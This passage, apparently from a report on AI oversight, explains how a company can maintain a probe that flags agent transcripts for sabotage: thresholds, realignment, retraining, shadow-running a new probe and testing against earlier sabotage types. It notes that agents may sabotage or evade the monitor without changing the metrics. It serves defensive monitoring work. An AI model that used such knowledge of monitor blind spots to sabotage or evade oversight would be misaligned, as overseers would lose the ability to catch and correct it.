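| When a new customer or tool arrives | A few hundred labelled transcripts from that setting | A lower catch rate at the usual number of flags |

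Many of these signs don't call for retraining. If the flag rate jumps after a model update but the ranking on stored transcripts is unchanged, the company needs only a new threshold. If the ranking has also worsened, the company should try realignment first. Retraining makes sense if realignment fails. It also makes sense if the monthly sample or the planted sabotage turns up bad transcripts that the probe scores low but a larger student can catch from the same input. If the larger student misses them too, the monitor probably needs more input. Agents or users who try to evade the monitor can succeed without changing any of these figures, so the company also needs adversarial tests.

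A retrained probe should first run alongside the old one without acting on its scores, as Anthropic's system did during its month of measurements. The company can set both probes to flag the same number of transcripts and send everything that either one flags to the second stage. The transcripts that only one probe flags will show which bad cases the new probe newly catches and which it now misses. The company should also compare the probes on the old test set, with every earlier kind of sabotage, because the AutoMonitor-Bench results show that training on one kind of misconduct can make a monitor miss another.
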